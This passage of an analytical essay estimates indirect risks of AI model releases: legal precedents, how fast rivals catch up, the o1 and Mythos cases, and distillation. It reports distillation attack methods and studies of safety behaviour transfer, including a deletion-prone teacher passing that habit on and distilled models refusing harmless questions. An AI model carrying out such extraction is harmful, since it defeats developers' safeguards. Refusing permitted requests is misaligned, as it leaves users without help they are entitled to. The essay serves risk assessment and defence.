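The US Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board studied in detail the effects of building and running the line. It noted that the line would lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but didn't fully analyze those effects. A lower court ruled that it should have, and all eight justices who took part disagreed, though for different reasons.

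Five justices held that a separate project breaks the chain of causation, even if it is foreseeable and wouldn't exist without the project under review. Pollution that drifts downriver from a building site can still count because it comes from the project itself, but a housing development built later beside a new highway doesn't. The board also had no authority over wells or refineries. The majority wanted courts to defer to an agency that draws a reasonable and "manageable line", because it thought lawsuits over remote effects had made infrastructure slow and expensive to build.

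By this reasoning, Alder could leave out Birch's model, which is clearly a separate project. It could probably leave out Cedar's too, because Cedar has to build a new model from Alder's answers, and the majority would presumably call that model a separate project. One might still argue that the answers are like the polluted water, since they leave Alder's system and carry some of its capability with them.

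The three other justices gave a narrower reason, which applies less well to AI developers. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an agency isn't responsible for effects it "could not lawfully have acted to avoid". Railways must carry whatever lawful cargo customers bring, and in her view the board had no power to reject the line because of what others would do with the oil. Alder, by contrast, can delay, restrict or cancel a model for any reason, including the effect on Birch.

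The two courts were also applying different laws. The British rules explicitly mention indirect effects, while the American statute refers to the impact of "the proposed action". And *Seven County* is mostly about what judges may force an agency to do. The majority distinguished this from good policy and best practice, and noted without criticism that the board had forecast the number of new oil wells even though it didn't have to. A developer that relies on the case is therefore addressing its legal duties, and still has to decide whether an assessment without Birch and Cedar is any good.

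### Farmland on another continent

Fuel regulators have gone further than either court by counting an effect that occurs entirely through a market. If a farmer in Iowa sells corn to an ethanol plant instead of a feed mill, feed becomes slightly scarcer and its price rises. A farmer in Brazil responds by clearing forest to plant more crops, which releases carbon. The plant has never dealt with the Brazilian farmer, who chooses freely. Regulators call this **indirect land-use change**, and California adds the estimated emissions to the ethanol's score.

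Nobody can trace the clearing of a particular piece of land to a particular tank of ethanol, so economists model world agriculture with and without the extra demand for ethanol and attribute the difference in cleared land to the fuel. Their estimates vary widely. *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008) estimated 104 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent from land-use change for each megajoule of corn ethanol, more than its total of 92 grams for gasoline. California adopted a figure of 30 grams in 2009 and cut it to about 20 in 2015.

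California counted biofuels' indirect effect on land use before economists agreed on its size. Leaving the effect out would have meant using a figure of zero, which was lower than nearly all the estimates. The state chose a number, used it to decide which fuels earned credits, and changed it when the models improved. The EU was more cautious. In 2015 it published estimates for reporting only and limited how much fuel from food crops could count toward its renewable energy targets. An AI developer that can't settle on a figure for acceleration could similarly limit the cause, for instance by waiting six months before publishing a new training method.

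The comparison makes AI forecasting look somewhat better than it is. Economists have decades of data on crop prices and planted land, whereas there have been only a few dozen major model launches, each in different circumstances. The regulator also sets one number for all ethanol plants, while Alder would be estimating the harm from its own product.

### A rule for including effects

An assessor can combine the useful parts of these tests in five steps:

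1. Describe the path in a sentence that names the developer's act, the party that reacts and the reaction. "If we launch in January, Birch will move staff onto automated hacking" is specific enough.
2. Look for evidence that the reaction is likely. At a minimum, check the company's own logs, what happened after earlier launches and what rivals have announced, and ask some outside forecasters.
3. Compare the developer's real options, including a later launch and no launch. If the reaction would be the same under all of them, it isn't an effect of the release. A claim that a rival would have released the same model anyway needs evidence like any other.
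4. If the reaction is likely and the options make a noticeable difference, include the effect. Follow it for as long as the evidence supports at least a rough range, then stop and explain why.
5. If the evidence is too thin, put the effect on a published list of effects without estimates, and say what evidence would be enough to move it off the list.

Under this rule, an effect that depends on another party's free choice can still be included unless that choice would be extraordinary. Beneficial effects have to pass the same steps. If Alder wants credit because Birch might copy its safeguards, Alder needs evidence that Birch is likely to copy them.

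Alder could take its estimate furthest for distillation, because account logs and training experiments both provide evidence. The demonstration effect on Birch would probably pass step 3 only if Alder is well ahead. Elm's skipped tests might have to go on the list, unless Elm had published a testing schedule and then shortened it. Dogwood's billion dollars might be easy to connect to Alder's launch if the investors publicly cited it, but the estimate would cover only the money, because Dogwood has no product yet.

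### Objections to the rule

The most obvious complaint is that including downstream effects takes too much time. The majority in *Seven County* described environmental reviews that grew to thousands of pages while projects waited, and Congress has capped most of them at 150 pages and two years. Safety teams are small, and studying Birch's hiring plans would leave them less time to test Alder's classifiers. A cap would help here too. Ten pages and two weeks are enough for a first attempt at the five steps, which is more than any developer has published so far.

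A more serious problem is that the developer judges the evidence. Alder could run a weak search at step 2, find nothing and move every inconvenient effect to the list. The minimum search makes this harder, and an outside reviewer can check whether Alder looked at its own logs. But a reviewer can't easily tell whether the forecasters were good or whether Alder asked them the right questions.

Some critics would say that a company is the wrong body to do this. Lord Sales, who dissented in *Finch*, thought that emissions from burning oil were a matter for national policy, not for a local council to decide. The pace of AI development is likewise too big an issue for Alder to manage, and governments have a better claim to decide how fast is too fast. But they would still need the information, and only Alder has its account logs and launch plans. The *Finch* majority made a similar point about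 the council, that an assessment is worth having even if someone else's policy decides the matter.

Double counting is also a risk. If Alder and Birch both report the harm from Birch's model, adding their reports together gives too high a total. The majority in *Finch* accepted that one effect can have several causes. That is the right approach to a decision about a single release, because Alder needs to know everything that depends on its choice, but dividing responsibility between the two companies requires different rules.

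Finally, publishing the assessment could cause some of the harm it describes. A detailed account of which methods Birch could infer from Alder's model would help Birch infer them. Alder could send the detailed account to a regulator in confidence, as the EU's code allows, and publish only the estimate and the kind of evidence behind it. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to notice if the estimate was too low.

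## Estimating how much sooner other developers catch up

To estimate a demonstration effect or the effect of imitation, Alder mainly needs to know how many months sooner Birch will have the capability because Alder released its model. This number is the **shift**. If Alder also has a rough idea of how dangerous Birch's model would be, it can convert the shift into a probability of harm and compare that probability with the direct risk.

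### The calculation

The calculation uses three quantities:

- The harm rate is the yearly chance of a severe incident through Birch's model while Birch has the capability. It counts only incidents that wouldn't happen without Birch's model, so it is low if Cedar already sells something equally dangerous. It drops to about zero once defenses are ready.
- The second quantity is the chance that Birch has the capability by a given month if Alder releases its model.
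- The third is the chance that Birch has it by the same month if Alder doesn't.

For each month, Alder subtracts the third quantity from the second and multiplies the result by the harm rate for that month. The sum over all months is the extra expected harm:

extra expected harm = Σ h(t) × [P₁(t) − P₀(t)]

Here t is the month, h(t) is the harm rate for that month, and P₁(t) and P₀(t) are the chances that Birch has the capability by month t with and without the release.

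Suppose, using invented figures separate from the earlier ones, that Alder's release carries a total direct risk of 0.1%. Birch catches up in 9 months if Alder releases and in 12 if it doesn't. Birch has weaker safeguards, so its model carries a 2% yearly chance of a severe incident until month 24, when hospitals and other targets will have fixed the flaws it can exploit.

Birch's model is dangerous for 15 months with the release and 12 months without it, so the release raises the chance of an incident from 2.0% to 2.5%. This increase of 0.5 percentage points is five times the direct risk. The increase would be the same if the defenses were ready at month 36, because both chances would grow by 2 points. If the defenses were ready by month 9, there would be no increase.

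Now suppose the launch also alarms the hospitals into finishing their repairs three months early, at month 21. The harm rate then differs with and without the launch, so Alder has to work out the total harm in each case and subtract. Birch's model is dangerous for 12 months in both cases, so the launch no longer adds to the harm from that model.

The table shows how much the release adds, in percentage points, for shifts between 0 and 6 months.

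| Shift | Defenses ready at month 24 either way | Defenses ready at month 21 if Alder releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1 month | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 3 months | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 months | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 6 months | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the release doesn't affect the defenses, a shift of only 18 days adds as much risk as the release does directly. So Alder can learn something useful without a precise estimate, by asking whether the shift is likely to be longer than a few weeks. The right-hand column is more favorable to a developer, but using it requires evidence that the defenders will finish sooner, and by how much.

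In practice, Alder won't know that Birch needs exactly 9 months or 12. It might have forecasts like these instead:

| Quarter after the planned launch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Birch has the capability, with the release | 0% | 10% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance without the release | 0% | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Difference in points | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

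The differences add up to 80 points, or 0.8 of a quarter, so the average shift is 2.4 months. At a harm rate of 0.5% per quarter, the release adds 0.4 percentage points of risk. If the harm rate is constant and Birch is certain to catch up eventually, Alder needs only the average shift from the forecasts.

Alder can repeat the calculation for other rivals, but it shouldn't just add the results together. The first dangerous model with weak safeguards probably accounts for most of the harm, because attackers who can already use that model gain less from the next one.

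### How far behind rivals are

The **lag** is much easier to measure. It is the time between the first model with a capability and a rival's model that matches it. Most published figures compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight ones. Open-weight models are reasonable stand-ins for Birch's, since anyone who downloads them can remove their safeguards.

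Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag between the two dates was four months. It was six months when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

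In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months. The most recent evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), which reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched a closed model from June in three new simulated attacks. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

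These figures depend heavily on the test, as the results for GLM-5.2 show. The Chinese company Z.ai released this model on June 16, 2026. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), both tested it, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb includes it in a chart based on an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
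|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, as charted by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking tests by CAISI and short hacking tasks by AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall tests by CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks by AISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

The first and last rows differ by more than three months, as much as the whole shift in the example. An assessor should therefore use the test closest to the harm in question. For attacks on hospitals, that is probably the simulated network attacks, although AISI considers them weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

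Published estimates of the lag are probably too short, for two reasons that Epoch AI gives. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and only 4 to 6 months on public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so a rival that has matched the best released model may still be behind an unreleased one.

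### Getting from a lag to a shift

A lag measures how long a rival took to catch up after the release, while the shift also depends on how long the rival would have taken without it. If Birch matches Alder after 9 months, the lag is 9 months whether Birch would otherwise have needed 9, 12 or 30. The main danger in using lags is crediting or blaming Alder's release for work that Birch had already planned.

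A very short lag leaves little room for a shift. If Birch matches Alder after two weeks, Birch must have done nearly all the work before the launch. The launch could still have persuaded Birch to release its model early, but that counts as haste rather than a shift. A long lag leaves more room for a shift but doesn't show that one occurred.

Alder could better estimate how much sooner its announcements lead rivals to catch up by comparing advances it announced with advances it kept secret. If rivals matched the announced advances after an average of 5 months and the secret ones after 8, the 3-month difference would be an estimate of how much time the announcements saved them. Alder has records of its own advances, but it would often have to guess when a rival first matched one.

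How companies choose their secrets biases this comparison. *Claude Mythos #3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage saying that Anthropic withheld the details of a research advance discussed in the Mythos Preview system card because it considered them sensitive. If companies mostly hide the ideas that rivals would find hardest to discover, secret advances will have long lags for that reason alone, and the comparison will overstate the effect of announcing. Leaks have the opposite effect, because rivals have already heard about some of the advances counted as secret. Alder could remove the first bias for minor techniques by choosing at random which to publish now and which to hold for six months, but no company is likely to do that with a major model.

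Forecasts conditional on release, like those OpenAI collected for GPT-4, are more practical. However, only one of the possible launches will happen, so nobody can ever score the difference between the forecasts. Forecasters may also take an early launch by Alder as evidence that the technology is easier than it looked, and so expect Birch sooner even if Birch pays no attention to Alder. This would exaggerate how much the launch speeds Birch up. Alder can reduce this second problem by telling the forecasters that its model is finished in both cases and that only the launch date differs.

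Alder, or preferably an outside researcher, could also interview current or former Birch employees, who know when the project began, how many people were on it and whether anything changed the week after the launch. Journalists sometimes get this kind of information. In April 2026, The Information reported that Google DeepMind had set up a "strike team" to improve its coding models, and three people with direct knowledge said the team was a direct response to Anthropic's releases, according to Natural 20's *Google's strike force, Claude joins the NSA and GPT-5.5 release*.

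That is about as close to Birch's reaction as public evidence gets, but it doesn't give a number of months. Interviews can also be biased in either direction. Engineers may prefer to think they had the idea first, and managers who want a larger budget may exaggerate how much a competitor's launch surprised them. People talk to journalists more about dramatic reorganizations than about projects that carried on as before, so published accounts probably overstate the effect. Dated records, such as when Birch started its first training run of the relevant kind, would be more reliable than memory.

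### OpenAI's o1 and the models that followed

OpenAI released previews of o1, the first reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published charts showing that o1 improved with more training and more time to work on each answer, but it didn't explain how it had trained the model, and it hid the full reasoning from users. Rivals had good evidence that the approach worked but few details about how to do it.

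Other developers matched o1 quickly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that Epoch AI described as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February, and by the end of March Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed o1 on Epoch AI's index. R1 came out about four months after the o1 previews, but only about one month after the full version, which Epoch AI dates to December 17, 2024.

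These dates are consistent with o1 speeding DeepSeek up a lot or not at all. DeepSeek may have seen o1, concluded that the approach worked and assigned its staff to it. Or it may have been training similar models before September and needed nothing from OpenAI. Four months seems short for a project started from scratch, which somewhat favors the second explanation. But it might be enough for a skilled team that only needed to know which of several ideas to pursue, and a demonstration helps that kind of team most.

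Adopting a method three months sooner can bring later capabilities forward by less than three months. On Epoch AI's index, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. Suppose that o1 led the whole field to adopt reasoning three months sooner, and that reasoning accounts for the entire difference in pace. The field would then have gained 8 extra points a year for a quarter of a year, or 2 points, which is about seven weeks of progress at the new pace. An assessor who estimates how much sooner a method was adopted should convert that into how much sooner capabilities arrive before multiplying by a harm rate.

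### Mythos Preview, announced but withheld

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to only about 40 organizations. It is a better test of demonstration effects than o1 because almost no rival could have used it or trained on its answers in the first two months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

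How soon OpenAI matched Mythos depends on the version of Mythos. AISI first tested an early version, which was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23 (*Introducing GPT-5.5*, 2026), completed it in 2 of 10. Anthropic had expected to be 6 to 18 months ahead of any other company's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but the gap seemed to be 16 days.

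AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version later completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's partners had received this newer version in April. OpenAI had nearly matched a preliminary version of the model, but not the one that Anthropic announced.

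Either way, OpenAI couldn't have built GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement 16 days earlier. This is the best recent evidence that rivals are often already developing similar capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that Anthropic hadn't made a special effort to make Mythos good at hacking. If the skill came with general improvement, other companies training better models could expect some of it too.

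Open-weight developers took longer. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came close to the leading US models in Z.ai's own hacking tests (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By the end of September, Anthropic put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, 2026). Those judgments suggest a lag of about four months, though Z.ai had a reason to overrate its model and Anthropic may have had a reason to raise alarm. Epoch AI's October figure, which places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, is less clear. Counting back from October gives March or April, around the time of the Mythos announcement, but counting back from the August release gives January or February, well before it.

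In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". His forecast was fairly accurate. Open-weight models took between four and seven months to catch up on the available tests, though these mostly measure attacks rather than bug-finding.

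The case allows a rough test of whether leading developers speed up their followers. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. If open-weight developers had been improving at their own steady pace, their usual lag of 4 to 7 months would have grown to 11 to 14 months, and they would have caught up between March and June 2027. Instead, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model than Mythos Preview, in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that the followers had sped up by roughly as much as the leader.

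There are at least three possible reasons. Rivals may have learned from the announcement, or they may have trained on the answers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale in June. Or a common cause, such as larger training runs, may have improved Mythos and everyone else's models at about the same time. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, and OpenAI had no time to react to Mythos, so a common cause probably explains about three of the seven months. That leaves about four for everything else, including copying. But Epoch AI's 90% ranges are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5, so the remainder could easily be zero.

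Mythos may not have been a jump outside hacking. Mowshowitz reports an analysis by Ramez Naam, who found that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models on Epoch AI's general index, but not the trend for the industry. On that reading, Claude went from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the analysis is meaningful. If Naam is right, rivals had little to learn from Mythos about general ability, though they may still have learned something about hacking.

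Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives a simpler explanation for Z.ai's success: the company is very good at this and has worked on the same line of models since 2021. That is plausible, but a skilled company is also well placed to act on a demonstration. Axios reports that Chinese developers were tuning their models specifically for hacking, which the announcement may have encouraged.

The announcement also brought some defensive work forward. Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws in their software. Across 21 organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that the increase may reflect the extra spending more than the model's skill. That distinction matters little here, because the launch also led to the spending. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, makes the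 related argument that people had been "sleeping on AI and cyber" until Mythos drew their attention to it.

But finding flaws doesn't fix them, and when Anthropic announced the model, developers had patched only about 1% of the flaws it had found, according to 80,000 Hours. So it's hard to tell which column of the first table describes Mythos Preview. If the launch sped up defenses by at least as many months as it sped up the arrival of the first weakly guarded rival, it added no risk through this channel and may have reduced it, but nobody knows either number to within a few months.

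### Whether others would have got there anyway

People who worry about AI risk have argued for years about whether some of their colleagues increased it. Before Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, several of them led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020, they also published research on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves predictably with more data, computing power and parameters (weights). Critics say that every competitor learned from this work what to do next, and that it brought a product like ChatGPT forward by years.

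The usual defense, called replaceability, is that if these researchers had refused, others would soon have done the same work, perhaps with less concern for safety. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei thought at the time that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, because being ahead would give careful people time to make the technology safe.

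Hao's reporting gives the critics their best evidence. After GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into large language models, but Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. They changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Hao also quotes a Chinese researcher who thought that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such an unproven idea. Even Google, which had invented the underlying architecture, didn't commit until it saw a popular product, so "someone else would have done it" seems a weak excuse for developing GPT-3 in 2020.

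However, other developers already had large language models before ChatGPT. Google announced PaLM, which had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, in April 2022, and a group at Tsinghua University released GLM-130B that August. Both models came after GPT-3 and may have been responses to it, but they make it harder to believe that the field would have waited many years for something like ChatGPT. The critics' estimate of the delay is a guess, and so is the defenders' assumption that it would have been short.

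Both sides may be right about different periods. In 2019, very few organizations were willing to spend heavily on language models, so one team's results could change the others' plans. By April 2026, several companies were training models of similar size with similar methods, and OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview before it had time to react to it. A developer defending a launch today can argue more convincingly than OpenAI could in 2020 that others would have released something similar anyway, at least for capabilities that come with general improvement. An unexpected method like the one behind o1 may still change other developers' plans, as one team's results could in 2019.

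The replaceability argument, that others would have got there anyway, is also incomplete without an estimate of when. In the worked example, Birch would have got there without Alder's release, but three months later, and its earlier arrival adds five times the direct risk. The argument works only if the shift is close to zero, or if defenses also arrive sooner by about the same amount.

Some defenders accept that they sped things up and argue that this was good. Anthropic mentions two possible reasons in its February report, besides competition with authoritarian states. The first is that earlier development makes companies more likely to build advanced AI with something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. The second is that companies become more likely to build it before computer hardware is as plentiful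 as it could be, which might prevent an even faster and more dangerous burst of progress later. In the formula, both effects would change the harm rate, making it depend on when Birch gets the capability as well as on how long Birch has it. They could reverse the sign of the result, but Anthropic doesn't estimate either effect.

Replaceability is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's hope that rivals will adopt its safety practices. If rivals learn that much from Anthropic about safety, they probably learn something about capabilities too. A company that assumes a shift of zero should explain why its example influences rivals' safety practices but not their capabilities.

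Even an assessor who finds replaceability mostly convincing shouldn't enter zero. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 60% chance that its launch won't affect Birch's timing, a 30% chance that it will bring Birch forward by three months and a 10% chance that it will do so by six months. The most likely shift is zero, but the average is 1.5 months. With an annual harm rate of 2% and no change in the timing of defenses, the launch adds 0.25 percentage points of risk, two and a half times the direct risk.

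## Estimating the effect of distillation

Distillation is the easiest indirect effect to observe because Cedar needs Alder's answers to train on, and it usually gets them by sending questions to Alder's own computers. Birch, by contrast, can learn from a launch without leaving any trace at Alder.

### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one. To distill Alder's model, the teacher, Cedar collects prompts and the teacher's answers. It then adjusts its own model, the student, so that those answers become more likely. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces this quantity:

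loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher generated. The loss approaches zero as q approaches 1 for every token.

This method, sequence distillation, needs only text. A company that distills its own model can also use logit distillation, which trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Outsiders can rarely see those probabilities, but they can ask the teacher to grade the student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

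The teacher's reasoning is usually the most valuable text, because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Copiers therefore try to extract the reasoning, and developers try to hide it.

### What developers have found in their logs

Most distillation prompts look harmless one at a time. In Anthropic's example, someone asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also found accounts that sent traffic in sync and shared payment methods. It identified the companies through IP addresses and request metadata, which in one case matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Another company, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

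Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. An exchange is one request and Claude's response.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
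| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | Did the same with users of certain coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days | Extracted Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
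| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Resold access to Claude through a shell company, probably to collect the exchanges |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | Bought transcripts from data vendors |

These counts and attributions are Anthropic's own claims. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a US think tank, describes Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

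Other developers have reported the problem. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has called attention to it since early 2025, and Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. It names five of the seven companies in the table, adds StepFun, and lists GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets. The advisory makes the accusations more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own logs.

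### From a count to an estimate

To get from the logs to an estimate of harm, an assessor has to answer five questions:

1. How much output did the copier take?
2. How much ability does that output give the copier's model?
3. Do the teacher's safeguards transfer as well?
4. How many months does the copier save, compared with its other options?
5. How much more harm is likely as a result?

A count of exchanges can be too low because developers can't always recognize copying. SenseTime's vendors had recorded the conversations of people using Claude for their own purposes, so the traffic probably looked ordinary. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, concludes that developers may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily but not the purchase of other people's conversations.

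The count can also be too high, because not every exchange becomes training data. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, but Anthropic can say only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. Alibaba also used Claude as a tool to help with research on model design, and an assessor should count that use separately.

Counts from different dates are hard to compare. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba over about six weeks, or 640,000 a day, according to SCSP. The September figure averages 1.6 million a day over an overlapping period. Alibaba may have taken more over time, or Anthropic may have become better at recognizing its accounts.

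### How much ability transfers

Alder can measure this by training a model on the same kind of transcripts and testing it, as Cedar did. Anthropic did so before its August risk report, and published some scores in October. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

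The article doesn't give the score of a student trained without Claude transcripts, and the result means little without that score. Hiding the full reasoning removes more than half of the copier's gain if that student would have scored 65%, but only about a fifth if it would have scored 40%. The right comparison is with a student trained on the best data Cedar could have obtained elsewhere, because Cedar wouldn't have left its model untrained.

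Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defenses have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the reduction is in reasoning tokens. The copiers' models probably lose a much smaller share of their ability, because a student model tends to learn more from its first million examples than from its tenth million. If Alibaba's exchanges had fallen by the same proportion, it would still have collected 1.5 to 15 million. Anthropic's August risk report treated roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack, if the copier's model really improved.

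It is also unclear how far the gains spread beyond the subjects in the transcripts. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the transcripts contain little about either, but it gives no numbers. An experiment in *Imprinting* (2026) found narrower gains. Its three student models improved on MMLU-Pro, the test closest to their training material, but mostly stayed near their original scores on tests of graduate-level science and instruction following. Both findings could be right, since reasoning collected from millions of varied tasks may teach more general skills than one kind of exercise. Alder should test its student on hacking directly, because a score on another subject could overstate or understate the student's hacking ability.

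### Whether caution transfers too

In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, it said that the safeguards "do not transfer". This is true of classifiers, account checks and monitoring, which run on Anthropic's computers and aren't part of the text that a student model is trained on. But a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests can transfer, because the student can learn it from the teacher's answers.

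*Imprinting* tested this with versions of the same teacher that were either more or less willing to accept harm. The students learned an ordinary task from these teachers but also picked up some of their attitude toward harm. Students of the unmodified teacher scored between the other two groups on all three measures of that attitude. The effect was weaker with Mistral-family teachers and varied across teacher-student pairs.

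Narrower habits seem to transfer less well through distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused almost every request containing a hidden trigger. Students trained only on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit substantially more. Benchmark performance transferred much more easily, even when the students saw only number sequences written by the teacher.

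Cedar has only text, like the students that inherited little. Like behavior set off by a hidden trigger, a refusal to help with biological weapons appears only in response to unusual requests, so a set of coding transcripts would contain few examples. If real refusals transfer the same way, Cedar's model might pick up some of the teacher's general caution and much of its skill, but few of its specific refusals.

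Distillation can also transfer dangerous habits. In one setting of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models with 8 billion parameters learned from a teacher of the same size that was prone to deleting things. The students deleted things 35.5% of the time, compared with a baseline of 1.2%. Rates in individual training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, so the researchers could not have reliably predicted the result of one run from another.

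Distillation can also make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary models refused 0.52%. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%), but in one privacy test they leaked information much less often (5.1% against 22.4%).

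These experiments don't support a single figure for how much safety behavior survives distillation, so Alder has to measure this in its own student. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of students usually check whether they kept the teacher's abilities, not its safety behavior. Alder should test whether its student refuses dangerous requests, then try to remove any refusals with a small amount of training and test again. If Cedar publishes its model's weights, anyone can try the same training on that model.

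### How many months the copier saves

The three agencies write that distillation leads to "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but Alder needs an estimate in months. It can make a rough one by dividing the student model's gain from distillation by the usual monthly gain of Cedar's models. If Cedar's models normally improve by 2 points a month on a hacking test and Alder's transcripts add 6 points, Cedar saves about three months.

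But Cedar may have other models to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which its employees judged to have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 still did well in Zhipu's own hacking tests, so Fable's safeguards may not have delayed Zhipu much.

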